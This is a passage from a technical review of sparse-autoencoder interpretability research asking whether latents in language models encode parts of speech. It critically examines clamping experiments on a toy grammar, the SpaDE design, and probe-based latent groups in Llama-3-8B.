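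The adjective latent is a little surprising, because sparsity was supposed to be the reason to expect meaningful latents at all. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments on artificial data, an average of 11 known properties were present at a time. Autoencoders that kept 11 latents active recovered the properties exactly. With 5 active, mixing affected every latent. With 18, some latents mixed several properties, but many others were correct. The things worth representing about a word in this grammar (which word it is, its category, its role, its position) presumably number far fewer than 128. So the adjective latent may be one of the correct ones, alongside mixed latents that also carry information about adjectives.

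Alternatively, the model's activations may already fall into a separate clump for each category. A latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and with only six clumps in 128 dimensions, many such boundaries separate one clump from the other five. An autoencoder with a thousand latents could easily learn one of them. The latent would then detect adjectives well without corresponding to anything the model adds to the activation.

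### How much depends on the training settings

Menon and colleagues measured how well an autoencoder preserved the model by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and counting how many of the resulting sentences were grammatical. They tested both ways of enforcing sparsity and four ways of normalising (rescaling) the vectors. These are their averages for the English fragment, over all widths and all strengths of the sparsity setting.

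| Normalisation | L1 penalty | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29% | 92.46% |
| Input and decoder directions, with an extra bias | 1.13% | 50.12% |
| Input only | 0.01% | 80.79% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.01% | 0.37% |

Reconstructions from autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty left the model with almost no grammatical ability. Top-k autoencoders did far better in three of the four cases and just as badly in the fourth. The team concluded that L1 autoencoders consistently fail to yield interpretable latents, but their own list includes an L1 latent for the arithmetic language. It marks the last token of an expression, with a correlation of 0.984.

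These averages are weak evidence against the L1 penalty itself. As the penalty approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder with up to eight times as many hidden units as inputs, which should be able to copy 128 numbers. An average of 0.29% suggests that most of the penalties were too strong or the training was too short. A later study of the same grammar, described below, trained its autoencoders for twice as many steps and got ReLU latents that separated the parts of speech to a useful degree.

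If a rescaling step that looks harmless lowers the share of grammatical sentences from 92% to below 1%, failing to find an adjective latent in one autoencoder is very weak evidence about the language model. Finding one calls for the same caution, because someone who tries many settings and reports the best latents will give a more favourable picture than a typical autoencoder would.

### Clamping the adjective latent

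To find out whether the model uses the adjective latent, Menon and colleagues fixed it at a chosen value while the model wrote. They first ran 1,280 sequences through the autoencoder and recorded the largest absolute value the latent reached, v_max. They then chose 11 evenly spaced values:

$$v_i = -v_{\max} + \frac{i}{10}\cdot 2v_{\max}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 10$$

If v_max were 5, the values would be the integers from −5 to 5. Zero switches the latent off. The negative values allow for the possibility that the latent works in the opposite direction from its description. ReLU never produces a negative latent, so these values are also outside the range the decoder was trained on.

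For each value of the adjective latent, the model started from only the start-of-text marker. The first block processed the tokens so far, and the encoder turned the result into latents. The team set the adjective latent to the chosen value, left the other latents unchanged, and passed them all through the decoder. The second block predicted the next token from this altered reconstruction. The model then added a token and repeated the procedure, with the clamp applied at every position. The team counted how often each part of speech occurred and calculated the share of sentences that were grammatical.

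If the second block used the latent to identify adjectives, setting it to v_max on every token should have made the model follow every word with a noun. Setting it to zero should have made the model fail to recognize real adjectives and sometimes put a verb after "loyal", making the sentence ungrammatical.

The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences stayed essentially the same across all 11 values at which the team clamped the adjective latent. They got the same null result when they clamped the latents for verbs, conjunctions and adverbs, and a latent in the arithmetic language. They concluded that the adjective latent is only correlational.

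### How the model can know an adjective without this latent

The model must register adjectives somehow, because it almost never writes an ungrammatical sentence and the grammar requires a noun after every adjective. So the null result means only that this latent, when varied within this range, doesn't carry that information to the output.

Other latents could carry the information that a word is an adjective. Up to 127 of them may be active on an adjective, and clamping the adjective latent does not change them. Suppose the total along the direction the second block uses to detect adjectives is 10, and the adjective latent contributes 0.5 of it. Switching that latent off would lower the total to 9.5, and the second block would still predict a noun. The latent's correlation with the category would still be 0.985, because correlation does not depend on scale.

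The latent's contribution could also be tiny because its decoder direction is short. The second block receives the latent's value multiplied by this direction, and the autoencoder did not fix the lengths of its decoder directions, so a latent might reach large values and still barely change the reconstruction. An L1 penalty would discourage such a latent by penalizing its large values, but top-k selection with 128 places to fill hardly discourages it.

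Alternatively, the second block may never use the adjective category. Because there are only ten adjectives, the MLP could have learned separately for each one that a noun comes next, in effect a lookup table. The model would then behave as though it had a category of adjectives without representing that category in any single place.

If other latents carry the same information, that would explain why switching the adjective latent off did nothing, but it is a weaker explanation for why switching it fully *on* at every verb and noun did nothing. A second block that read this direction would then have received conflicting signals at most positions. The lack of effect at v_max suggests that the change was too small to matter or that the second block largely ignores the direction. Measuring how far the clamp moved the reconstruction would separate these possibilities. A stronger test of the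 model itself would replace the whole activation of an adjective with that of a verb and check whether the next prediction changes to match.

The study concludes that most latents from standard training have no causal effect on the model. Four null results for parts of speech, from a search that selected latents by the words they are active on, are weak evidence for this. There is independent evidence that such a search tends to miss the latents that change output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored latents of natural-language models separately on how well they capture input patterns and how clearly they affect output, and found that few score high on both. The adjective latent may therefore only capture an input pattern, and other latents in the same autoencoder may affect adjectives in the output.

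### Training latents to have effects

Menon and colleagues took a different route and changed the training. They added a third term to the loss, next to the ones for reconstruction and sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{recon} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sparse} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{caus}$$

The new term, which they call the causal loss, uses pairs of tokens. For each token in a sequence, they find the token in the same sequence whose latent vector is nearest to its own. Call the two latent vectors l₁ and l₂, and let g stand for everything that comes after the encoder: the decoder, the second block and the layer that produces a score for each possible next token. Then

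$$\mathcal{L}_{caus} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big),\ \ \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew at each training step. In words, mixing two tokens' latents should give the same mixture of their outputs.

For example, suppose the score for some noun is 8 after the first token and 2 after the second. With λ at one half, the mixed latents should give a score of 5. If the score instead stays at 2 until the mixture passes some threshold and then jumps to 8, it is off by 3 at the halfway point, for a squared error of 9. The loss is zero only if the output changes linearly with the latents. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the output do so, and leaves the language model unchanged.

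The idea comes from image research, where pairs of similar pictures, such as neighbouring frames of a video, help an autoencoder separate the factors that vary between them. Here each pair is two tokens that come from the same sequence and have similar latent vectors, so the method needs no labels.

Despite its name, the "causal loss" does not require a latent to affect the output. A latent with no effect satisfies the condition perfectly, since it contributes nothing to either side. As the team acknowledge, the term rewards linearity, favouring latents whose effects add up simply. Only clamping can show whether a given latent has an effect.

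This time clamping had effects, and they matched the grammar. Raising adjective latents made nouns more common, raising verb latents made verbs rarer, and raising adverb latents made conjunctions and further adverbs more common. So this small model's activations do contain directions that act like "this is an adjective", and they affect its second block. The earlier null result came from the choice of latent or from the autoencoder that supplied it.

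But the team found several new latents for each part of speech. They tested these in sets of different sizes, clamping every latent in a set to the same value. The largest sets had 15 latents for adjectives, 5 for verbs and 13 for adverbs. The language has only ten adjectives, so this autoencoder used more latents for adjectives than there are adjectives. Training for effects produced a group of latents where ordinary training had produced a single, closely matching one. Even in a language of sixty words, the latent that best detects a category can differ from the latents that best control it.

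### The loss of grammar

Once clamping noticeably changed the mix of parts of speech, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. Menon and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings that autoencoders have trouble separating factors correlated in the data. They also compare it with reports that steering larger models makes their text less coherent.

A simpler explanation, at least for adjectives, is that the clamp applies at every position, so the second block receives a signal after every word that a noun comes next. After a noun, this pushes the model towards another noun, which the grammar never allows. Clamping would ruin the sentences just as thoroughly if the adjective latent were perfectly separate from everything else the model represents. The sentences could stay grammatical only if the clamp were limited to positions where an adjective would be acceptable.

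Raising the adjective latents at a single position would avoid the problem. An experimenter could raise them on one subject noun, where the model would normally continue with a verb or a conjunction, and check whether it produces a noun next and then completes the sentence normally. If the rest of the sentence also went wrong, that would be evidence that the latents were entangled with something else.

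### Why only adjectives, verbs and adverbs

The autoencoders with the causal loss had latents for only three parts of speech, the three for which the current word alone determines what may follow. Menon and colleagues explain this by the loss's preference for linear effects. The MLP in the second block applies one simple nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications, so it is fairly close to linear, while attention is much less so. The loss should therefore favour latents that act through the MLP over those that have to act through attention, as a latent for nouns presumably would. The same reasoning would explain why the causal loss produced no interpretable latents for brackets or arithmetic, where the model has to keep count over long distances.

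To check this, the team clamped an adjective latent to its maximum and traced the change through the second block. Ignoring some normalisation, the block's output is a sum of three parts:

$$L_1(x) = x + \mathrm{attn}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x + \mathrm{attn}(x)\big)$$

The researchers set one of the three parts at a time to its clamped value and left the other two unchanged. They then used KL divergence to compare the resulting predictions with those of an unclamped run and a fully clamped run. KL divergence is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. For scale, with natural logarithms, the divergence between being certain of an outcome and giving it a one-in-four chance is 1.39.

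| Part that changes | Divergence from the run without the clamp | Divergence from the fully clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| The activation x, copied directly to the output | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| The output of attention | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| The output of the MLP | 1.29 | 0.0065 |

Changing only the MLP's output reproduces nearly all of the clamp's effect, and changing either of the other parts has almost no effect. When an adjective latent has an effect in this model, it acts through the MLP.

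The MLP's input includes the output of attention, so the clamp might reach the MLP directly or through attention. The team's explanation holds only if the route is direct. They compared the two routes, but in the published figures as printed, almost the entire effect goes through attention, which contradicts their own equations. Two row labels may have been swapped. Until someone reruns the comparison, the claim that these latents bypass attention is plausible but not established.

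The missing parts of speech are weak evidence about the language model. The team present the selection as a bias of their method. A latent for nouns that works through attention could exist and be important, but this loss would steer the autoencoder away from it.

### Clusters, and latents shared between categories

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares one author with the first, uses the same grammar. It argues that every autoencoder design assumes something about how properties are laid out in the activations, and will miss properties laid out differently.

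A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it picks out a cluster of activations well at the edge of the data and poorly in the middle. In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, the best latents of both designs reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line can separate from the rest, but at most about 0.5 on one that no line can separate. Top-k is limited by its fixed k, because some categories may vary in many more ways than others.

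The team designed an alternative that they call SpaDE. Each of its latents has a point in the activation space instead of a direction, and is active when the activation lies close to that point compared with the points of other latents:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)), \qquad d(x, W)_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$$

Here wᵢ is the point belonging to latent i, and λ is a learned scale. Sparsemax turns the distances into non-negative values that add up to 1, most of them exactly zero. The number of active latents can differ from one token to the next.

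For the grammar experiment, Hindupur and colleagues trained new two-block transformers of the same width, with two attention heads instead of four, and autoencoders with 256 latents. They then used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the three directions in which they vary most, and the parts of speech appeared as clusters. This supports the suspicion raised above that, in such a small language, the activations are already sorted by category and a latent only has to separate one cluster from the rest.

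The number of dimensions needed to account for 99% of a cluster's variation differed between parts of speech, so top-k autoencoders needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well.

They also checked which latents tend to be active on the same tokens. In the ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders, some latents that mainly belonged to different parts of speech were active together. SpaDE had no such overlap, and its best latents reached an F1 score of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and they reached their best scores at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favored the older designs, because the team reported their best result from a range of settings but ran SpaDE with settings carried over from the artificial clusters.

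These findings can be consistent with an adjective latent that correlates at 0.985, because the two studies measured different things. Menon and colleagues reported the best latent they could find for each category, and a few latents can match a single category closely even if many others respond to several. Faint activity also affects the two scores differently. In their cluster experiment, Hindupur and colleagues counted a latent as active whenever its activation exceeded one millionth, so an adjective latent that was barely active on every verb would lose much of its precision, while its correlation with adjectives would hardly change.

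The lower F1 scores alone don't support the team's inference that some parts of speech are hard to separate with a flat boundary. An autoencoder learns boundaries that help it reconstruct activations, so it may miss one that separates parts of speech well. A linear probe trained on the labels would test this directly.

SpaDE gives the cleanest match between latents and parts of speech in this grammar, and its design doesn't assume that features are directions. Its perfect latents mark regions around points. In the terms of the previous section, they are evidence that the activations of a category cluster, but they don't show whether the model adds a fixed vector for adjectives.

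### What ten unambiguous words per class leave untested

In this grammar, every word belongs to only one category, unlike the English word "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. No experiment on these models can therefore show whether a latent responds to the category or to a list of ten words. Menon and colleagues' adjective latent would have the same correlation either way.

A successful linear probe would be almost no evidence of an adjective category here. Sixty word vectors in 128 dimensions will normally be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so some set of probe weights will reproduce any grouping of the words, including ten picked at random. Position and context complicate this a little after the first block, but the basic problem remains. The autoencoder's result is somewhat more informative, because the autoencoder was trained without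 labels showing which ten words belong together.

Even nouns and verbs are closed classes in the artificial language, and each of their words appears many times in training. In English, many nouns and adjectives are rare, and speakers can use a new adjective correctly after hearing it once. The closest test in the artificial language would be to add an eleventh adjective late in training, in only a few sentences, and check whether the existing adjective latent is active on it. If it were, the latent would have to represent more than the original ten adjectives.

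The ten adjectives are also interchangeable. English adjectives differ in how they affect what comes next. For example, "corporate" makes some nouns far more likely than "purple" does. Representing many kinds of adjective, possibly with a latent for each, therefore helps a model predict English, but representing more than one kind would not help a model predict the artificial grammar.

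## Parts of speech in the latents of a natural-language model

Llama-3-8B was trained on ordinary text, which contains thousands of adjectives and many words that belong to more than one part of speech. Bondielli and colleagues looked for all 17 Universal Dependencies tags among the 131,072 latents of one autoencoder for this model and found no tag that corresponded to a single latent. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" required the fewest latents, about four, while adjectives required about 81.

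Menon and colleagues scored individual latents, whereas the Llama study scored groups of latents. This difference may explain part of the contrast between their results, so the details of how the Llama team formed its groups are important.

### One probe for each tag

The text comes from GUM, a corpus that students at Georgetown University collect and annotate as part of a course. Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM* lists 252,284 tokens in 14,353 sentences, from genres including academic writing, fiction and conversation. Annotators tag the words by hand with a different tag set, and a program converts their tags to the 17 universal part-of-speech tags.

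Bondielli and colleagues fed the sentences to Llama, recorded the residual stream at layer 30 and passed it through the autoencoder. EleutherAI released this autoencoder as part of *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, a set it trained on a different corpus, RedPajama. All but 826 of the latents were active at least once on GUM, so very few are dead.

For each tag, the team then trained a logistic probe to separate the words with that tag from all other words. The standard form of such a probe finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

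$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_t s_t \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_t (w \cdot z_t + b)}\big)$$

Here z_t is the latent vector at token t, and y_t is 1 if the token has the tag and −1 if it doesn't. The first term is the L1 penalty, and C sets how much the prediction errors count relative to it. The team set C to 0.1. A smaller C would leave fewer latents with a nonzero weight.

The factors s_t balance the two classes so that all the adjectives together count as much as all the other words together. The training portion of GUM has about 14 other tokens for every adjective, so a missed adjective adds about as much to the probe's loss as 14 false positives of the same size. This biases the probe towards labelling words as adjectives.

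The team tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation on the training portion. The probes had high F1 scores for most tags and did much better than a control with random labels. Punctuation and the closed classes were generally the easiest to recover. Among the open classes, nouns and verbs were the easiest.

The probes were less sparse than one might expect. The adjective probe kept 8,877 nonzero weights, or 7% of all latents, though the training portion contains only 11,489 adjectives. Many of these weights probably correct mistakes on a few words. The team had to shorten the list to find the latents that matter most for a tag.

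### How many latents each tag needs

For a tag c, the team kept only the latents with positive weights and sorted them from the highest weight to the lowest. Let L_c^(k) be the first k latents on this list. The group for the tag is the shortest stretch from the top of the list that reaches 95% coverage:

$$k_c^{*} = \min\big\{k : \mathrm{Cov}_c\big(L_c^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.95\big\}$$

Coverage, as before, is the share of the tag's tokens on which at least one latent in the group is active.

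The study shows most group sizes only in a chart, but it gives each one as a percentage of the tag's nonzero weights. Multiplying that percentage by the tag's number of nonzero weights gives the sizes in the last column below. For adjectives, 0.91% of 8,877 is 81.

| Tag | Nonzero weights | Latents in the group (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| ADJ | 8,877 | 81 |
| ADV | 5,218 | 72 |
| PROPN | 5,252 | 60 |
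| VERB | 7,404 | 52 |
| INTJ | 1,010 | 38 |
| NOUN | 10,043 | 34 |
| AUX | 2,651 | 28 |
| PRON | 2,623 | 20 |
| SCONJ | 3,762 | 17 |
| ADP | 6,511 | 16 |
| NUM | 1,001 | 12 |
| DET | 2,647 | 11 |
| PART | 1,694 | 8 |
| CCONJ | 645 | 4 |
| X | 916 | 82 |
| SYM | 460 | 26 |
| PUNCT | 2,129 | 7 |

The study reports four of these sizes directly (nouns, proper nouns, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions), and they match the calculated sizes. An open class has an average of 56 latents in its group, and a closed class has 14 or 15.

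The small number of words in closed classes might fully explain the ordering. According to Universal Dependencies, the determiners in GUM have only 29 distinct forms. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret the ordering mainly as a difference in how varied the words of each class are, and hesitate to interpret it as a difference in how abstractly the model represents them.

The 81 latents in the adjective group cannot all be latents for single words. According to Universal Dependencies, the whole treebank has 16,637 adjective tokens, with 2,677 different forms. A group with 95% coverage can miss at most 832 of those tokens. Each form it misses altogether accounts for at least one missed token, so the group must be active on at least 1,845 different forms, an average of more than 20 per latent. At least some of the latents must therefore respond to something that many adjectives share,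 though that need not be their part of speech.

The number of distinct word forms also doesn't explain why some open classes have larger groups of latents than others. Adjectives rank only fourth in number of forms, presumably behind nouns, proper nouns and verbs, but all three of those classes have smaller groups. Nouns need fewer than half as many latents as adjectives. Either Llama has broader latents for nouns than for adjectives, or group size depends on something other than how the model organises the category.

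### What the group sizes measure

Coverage ignores activity on other words, so a small group can come from a latent that matches the category or from one that is active nearly everywhere. A large group is just as hard to interpret, because the procedure adds latents in order of weight and does not look for the smallest sufficient set. The adjective group might consist of 81 narrow latents, each active on a few percent of adjectives. Or it might consist of 80 rare latents with little combined coverage, followed by one that is active on most adjectives and ends the count. Either composition would fit the team's report that on most tokens at least 1 to 4% of the tag's group is active, which is roughly one to three of the 81 adjective latents. A curve of coverage against the number of latents added would distinguish them.

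Sorting the latents by weight without first rescaling them also moves weakly activating latents up the list, and the study mentions no rescaling. Each weight multiplies its latent's activation, so a latent whose usual activation is 0.2 needs a weight of 5 to have the same influence as a latent whose usual activation is 5 and whose weight is 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the latent's typical activation would give a better ranking.

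The L1 penalty also makes a group's membership partly arbitrary, because it tends to keep only one of two latents that carry the same information. Such overlap is common enough to matter. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of latents that are active together in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, especially in small autoencoders. They argue that some of these clusters have a meaning that no member has alone. If Llama's latents behave similarly, a list of 81 adjective latents may leave out many equally good ones.

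The team varied the penalty strength C and the coverage threshold. Changing C barely affected how well the selected latents predict the tags, and lowering the threshold reduced performance by about five points with a third as many latents. These checks show that the predictions are robust, but not whether the probes would select the same latents again. To test that, the team would have to retrain the probes on different samples of sentences and compare the lists.

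### Tags with a dominant latent and tags without one

A group of eleven might still contain one latent that does most of the work. For several tags, the weights suggest that it does.

| Tag | Highest weight of any latent |
|---|---|
| DET | about 5.5 |
| PUNCT | about 5.5 |
| CCONJ | about 4.3 |
| PRON | about 2.7 |
| VERB | about 2.2 |
| ADJ | 0.80 |
| PROPN | 0.77 |
| ADV | 0.73 |

In a logistic probe, each additional unit of a latent's activation multiplies the odds of the tag by e raised to the latent's weight. This factor is about 245 for the top determiner latent (number 75751) and 2.2 for the top adjective latent. The comparison is rough because the two latents' activations may be on different scales. But the top determiner latent also has a much larger weight than the next ones on its list, whereas the weights on the adjective list decline gradually.

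The finding that no single latent matches a tag is therefore better supported for adjectives than for determiners. If Llama's autoencoder had an adjective latent like the one in the artificial grammar, active on nearly every adjective and nothing else, an L1 probe should give it most of the weight, since no other combination could separate the classes with so small a penalty. The probe instead spreads its weight fairly evenly across latents, which is good evidence that this autoencoder has no such latent at layer 30.

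The result for determiners does not rule out a single latent that nearly meets the 95% threshold. A latent that is active on 90% of determiners and almost never on other words would deserve to be called a determiner latent, but the procedure would still have to add more latents to reach the threshold. Latent 75751 might be like that, or it might be active only on "the".

To settle this, someone would have to calculate the precision and recall of each latent for each tag and report the best. The study gives no such scores for single latents, nor correlations like those Menon and colleagues reported. The two studies seem to disagree, but they have never applied the same score to their latents. Bondielli and colleagues have released the activations and tags, so the comparison would not require running Llama again.

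### The 498 latents together

By the calculation above, the sizes of the 17 groups add up to 568, but the groups contain only 498 distinct latents because 12% of these belong to two or more groups. The team used these 498 latents as the only input to a single classifier that chooses among all 17 tags.

In cross-validation, this classifier reached an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro-F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 averages the tags' F1 scores, counting rare tags as much as common ones. A probe on all the latents reached 0.88 and 0.78, and a probe on the raw activations did somewhat better than either. A linear classifier can therefore learn nearly as much about parts of speech from less than 0.4% of the autoencoder's latents as from all of them.

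The study also reports two higher scores, 0.89 and 0.81, from what it calls a train/test evaluation. The token counts by tag for these scores add up to 177,410, the size of the training portion. The test portion is far smaller. Grew's *English GUM*, a page from a search tool for treebanks, lists 1,464 test sentences, or about 26,000 tokens at GUM's average sentence length. The classifier may therefore have been tested on the text it was trained on, so the cross-validation scores are safer to rely on. Even those may be slightly too high, because the team chose the 498 latents using the whole training portion, including the fifths held back in cross-validation.

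By the same breakdown, adjectives had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.84. Nouns and verbs each had an F1 of 0.90, and determiners had an F1 of 0.94. The rarest tags had poor precision: 0.36 for interjections, 0.33 for symbols and 0.14 for the leftover tag X. Recall for all three was about 0.9 or higher, so the classifier finds most of these words but also assigns their tags to many words that belong to other categories.

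To check that the choice of latents mattered, the team swapped some of the 498 for latents picked at random.

| Share of the 498 latents kept | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The steep drop in accuracy shows that not just any 498 latents would do, but random latents are a weak baseline. If the autoencoder keeps 192 latents active at each token, a usual setting for this model, an average latent is active on 0.15% of tokens, and 498 random latents provide fewer than one active latent per token on average. On many tokens, the classifier would then have no input and could only guess. A harder test would replace each selected latent with a random one that is active equally often. If accuracy fell just as far, that would show that the selected latents are informative about parts of speech, rather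 than just active often.

### An adjective sets off about three groups

The team tested its groups on GUM's test portion without further training, counting a group as active on a token if any of its latents was active there. The adjective group was active on 94.4% of adjectives, just under the 95% at which the team had stopped adding latents. Most other groups did as well or better. The main exception was the group for X, which fell to 72.7%. The procedure had chosen that group's 82 latents from only 331 examples, so many of them probably fit few tokens beyond those examples.

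These groups also respond to words outside their own category. Write M_{c,c'} for the share of tokens with tag c on which the group for tag c' is active. The team defines the distinctiveness of a tag as

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

D is the recall of the tag's own group divided by the average number of groups, out of 17, that a token with this tag activates. If every group were equally likely to be active on the token, D would be 1/17, or 0.06, which the team uses as its chance level. D averaged 0.27 over all tags. Dividing the recall by D gives the average number of active groups, which for adjectives is 0.944 / 0.305 ≈ 3.1. On average, an adjective activates about two groups besides its own.

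| Tag | Recall of its own group | Distinctiveness | Groups set off by one token (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DET | 0.977 | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| NOUN | 0.949 | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| ADJ | 0.944 | 0.305 | 3.1 |
| VERB | 0.952 | 0.303 | 3.1 |
| CCONJ | 0.976 | 0.261 | 3.7 |
| PRON | 0.970 | 0.225 | 4.3 |
| ADV | 0.960 | 0.217 | 4.4 |
| X | 0.727 | 0.122 | 6.0 |
| INTJ | 0.924 | 0.093 | 9.9 |

Distinctiveness measures how many groups of latents respond to words with a given tag, not how often that tag's own group responds to other words. Bondielli and colleagues explain a score of 1 as meaning that a tag's latents are active only on words with that tag, but their formula does not require this. If the adjective group were active on every word in the corpus, and no other group were ever active on an adjective, adjectives would still score 1, even though their group would not distinguish them from other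 words.

The published numbers allow an estimate for all the groups combined. When tags are weighted by their frequency in the training portion, an average token activates about 3.3 groups, of which at most one can be correct. By this estimate, roughly 29% of the groups' activations on natural text are correct.

Despite this low precision, a classifier gets 87% of tags right from the same latents. It takes into account how strongly each latent is active and can subtract evidence as well as add it, so a latent that responds to both adjectives and nouns is useful as long as others separate the two. Counting a group as active whenever any member is active ignores these differences in strength and the evidence against a tag. The low precision is largely due to this rule, and the latents as a set are much more informative than it suggests.

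Among the groups for other parts of speech, adjectives mostly activate those for nouns, adverbs and proper nouns. The team attributes this to nouns that modify other nouns, words that can be both adjective and adverb, and the frequent placement of adjectives beside nouns. Interjections are unusual in that the average one activates ten groups. The team suggests that this is because annotators put very different words under this tag, including "like", "well" and "God". The position of interjections in the sentence may also matter.

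### Short sentences and the first token

The team also wrote its own sentences using 160 nouns and 20 verbs. It put the nouns, half of which name living things, into frames such as "There is a dog", "I see the dog" and "I have a dog", in both singular and plural. The verbs, half regular and half irregular, followed "I", as in "I walk". Further versions added an adjective or adverb and then punctuation. The team wrote every sentence in both the present and past tense.

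The groups' precision of 19% on these sentences is even lower than the estimate for natural text. Adding words raised it in every frame.

| Sentence pattern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| I + verb | 0.162 | 0.975 |
| I + verb + adverb | 0.175 | 0.970 |
| I + verb + adverb + punctuation | 0.191 | 0.975 |

Every word has one correct tag, so we can calculate from these scores how many groups were active in each sentence. "I walk" had 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 correct activations, and dividing by the precision gives about 12 active groups. Adding an adverb raises the total to 16.6, and then adding punctuation raises it to 20.4, so each of these tokens activates about four groups. If the verb activates a similar number, "I" activates about eight, nearly twice the average for pronouns in the treebank.

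The explanation is almost certainly that the probes selected, for several groups, some latents that respond to whatever token comes first in the text. The first token is half of the data in a two-word sentence but about one word in 18 in GUM, so the short sentences make the groups look worse than they are on ordinary text.

First-token latents might also explain why interjections score poorly. GUM includes transcripts of conversations, podcasts and court hearings, where speakers often begin sentences with "yeah" or "well". If interjections often come first in a sentence, they will activate every group that contains a first-token latent. Repeating the test on interjections from the middle of sentences would show how much of their poor score comes from position.

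Recall was lower, at 0.80 to 0.85, for sentences with "There is" or "There was". This is a little under one missed word per sentence, regardless of sentence length, so the missed word is probably one that all of these sentences share, either "there" or the form of "be".

The labels may contribute to this. The team treats "is" in "There is a dog" as an auxiliary, and apparently does the same with "have" in "I have a dog". Universal Dependencies treats both as main verbs. The auxiliary group was still active on nearly every "have" in that sentence frame (recall was 0.98), so some of its latents may respond to the form "have" whatever its function.

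The sentences provide some support for the groups. Adding an adverb or punctuation activated latents from the matching group, just as adding "loyal" activated adjective latents. But some adjective latents were already active in sentences with a noun and no adjective, and some adverb latents were already active in sentences with only a verb, so the added word increased the activity of a group that was already partly active.

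### Layers 2 and 15

The team repeated much of the analysis near the beginning and in the middle of Llama.

| Measure | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nonzero weights per tag | 3,105 | not given | 3,697 |
| Latents in the union of all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Group size, nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Group size, proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
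| Group size, prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Group size, subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

The classifier's accuracy on the selected latents stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. Macro-F1 seems to have risen slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79 to 0.81, but the rise may not be real, because the last figure matches the doubtful train/test score and the cross-validation score at layer 30 was 0.76.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that their results are stable across layers, with some redistribution among the tags. The total number of latents and how well they predict the tags are stable, but the sizes of the individual groups are less so. At layer 2, prepositions, a closed class, have 71 latents and nouns have only 12, while at layer 30 nouns have more than prepositions. The group for subordinating conjunctions grows sevenfold by layer 15 and then shrinks by two thirds. The rule that closed classes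 have compact groups therefore describes layer 30 better than it describes Llama as a whole.

Distinctiveness roughly doubles between layers 2 and 15. If the groups at layer 2 also cover about 95% of their tokens, an average token activates more than six of those groups, compared with three or four in later layers. The twelve noun latents at layer 2 may simply be very active, in which case their small number is weak evidence of how the early layers represent nouns.

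### The search for a second survey

These results all come from one model, one family of autoencoders and one language, as the team acknowledges. As of October 2026, no other study seems to have searched the latents of a natural-language model for each part-of-speech tag in turn. Sun and colleagues came closest when they compared Gemma 2's dense latents with the tags of the Brown Corpus, but they left out the sparser latents, where an adjective latent would have to be.

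*Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* examines number, gender and tense in Llama-3 and in Aya-23, a multilingual model. It reports latents that respond to the same grammatical property in several languages, even in a model whose training text was more than 90% English. It describes these latents as highly specific to one property and easy to interpret, though probably biased towards the way English works. If a latent can represent the plural across languages, then autoencoders can learn at least some grammatical categories. However, the plural is a narrower property than being an adjective, and many languages mark it with an ending, so this result does not predict whether autoencoders will learn parts of speech.

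*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists Russian latents with automated labels that mention grammar. One label describes endings that mark case, number, gender and tense, and that help identify "noun, adjective, and verb forms". A latent that matched this label would respond to inflected nouns, adjectives and verbs without distinguishing between them. The label itself is doubtful, because the tokens listed with it include the beginning of the name Alexander and "на", which on its own is a preposition meaning "on".

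*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the latents active on the English word "growing" in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Only four were active. The two strongest marked the word as the "-ing" form of "grow", and none of the four stood for verbs in general. This example was chosen because it involves so few latents. According to the paper, most words activate more, including some that are hard to interpret. One word in a very small model can't establish a pattern, but the example fits the Llama result, in which several partial descriptions of a word together make its part of speech recoverable.

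A second survey would be most informative in a language with richer inflection, such as Czech, because a single latent might capture adjectives more easily when their endings mark them. The survey would have to examine latents beyond each word's first token, or it would miss the endings of adjectives that the tokeniser splits.

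## Whether the latents track categories or word forms

As the example of "the" showed, latents for a few words could cover most determiners without anything in the model representing determiners as a class. Explaining the Llama results in general this way takes three premises:

1. Most English word forms nearly always have the same tag.
2. Autoencoders learn latents that respond to particular word forms.
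3. A probe can combine such latents until they cover a tag and predict it.

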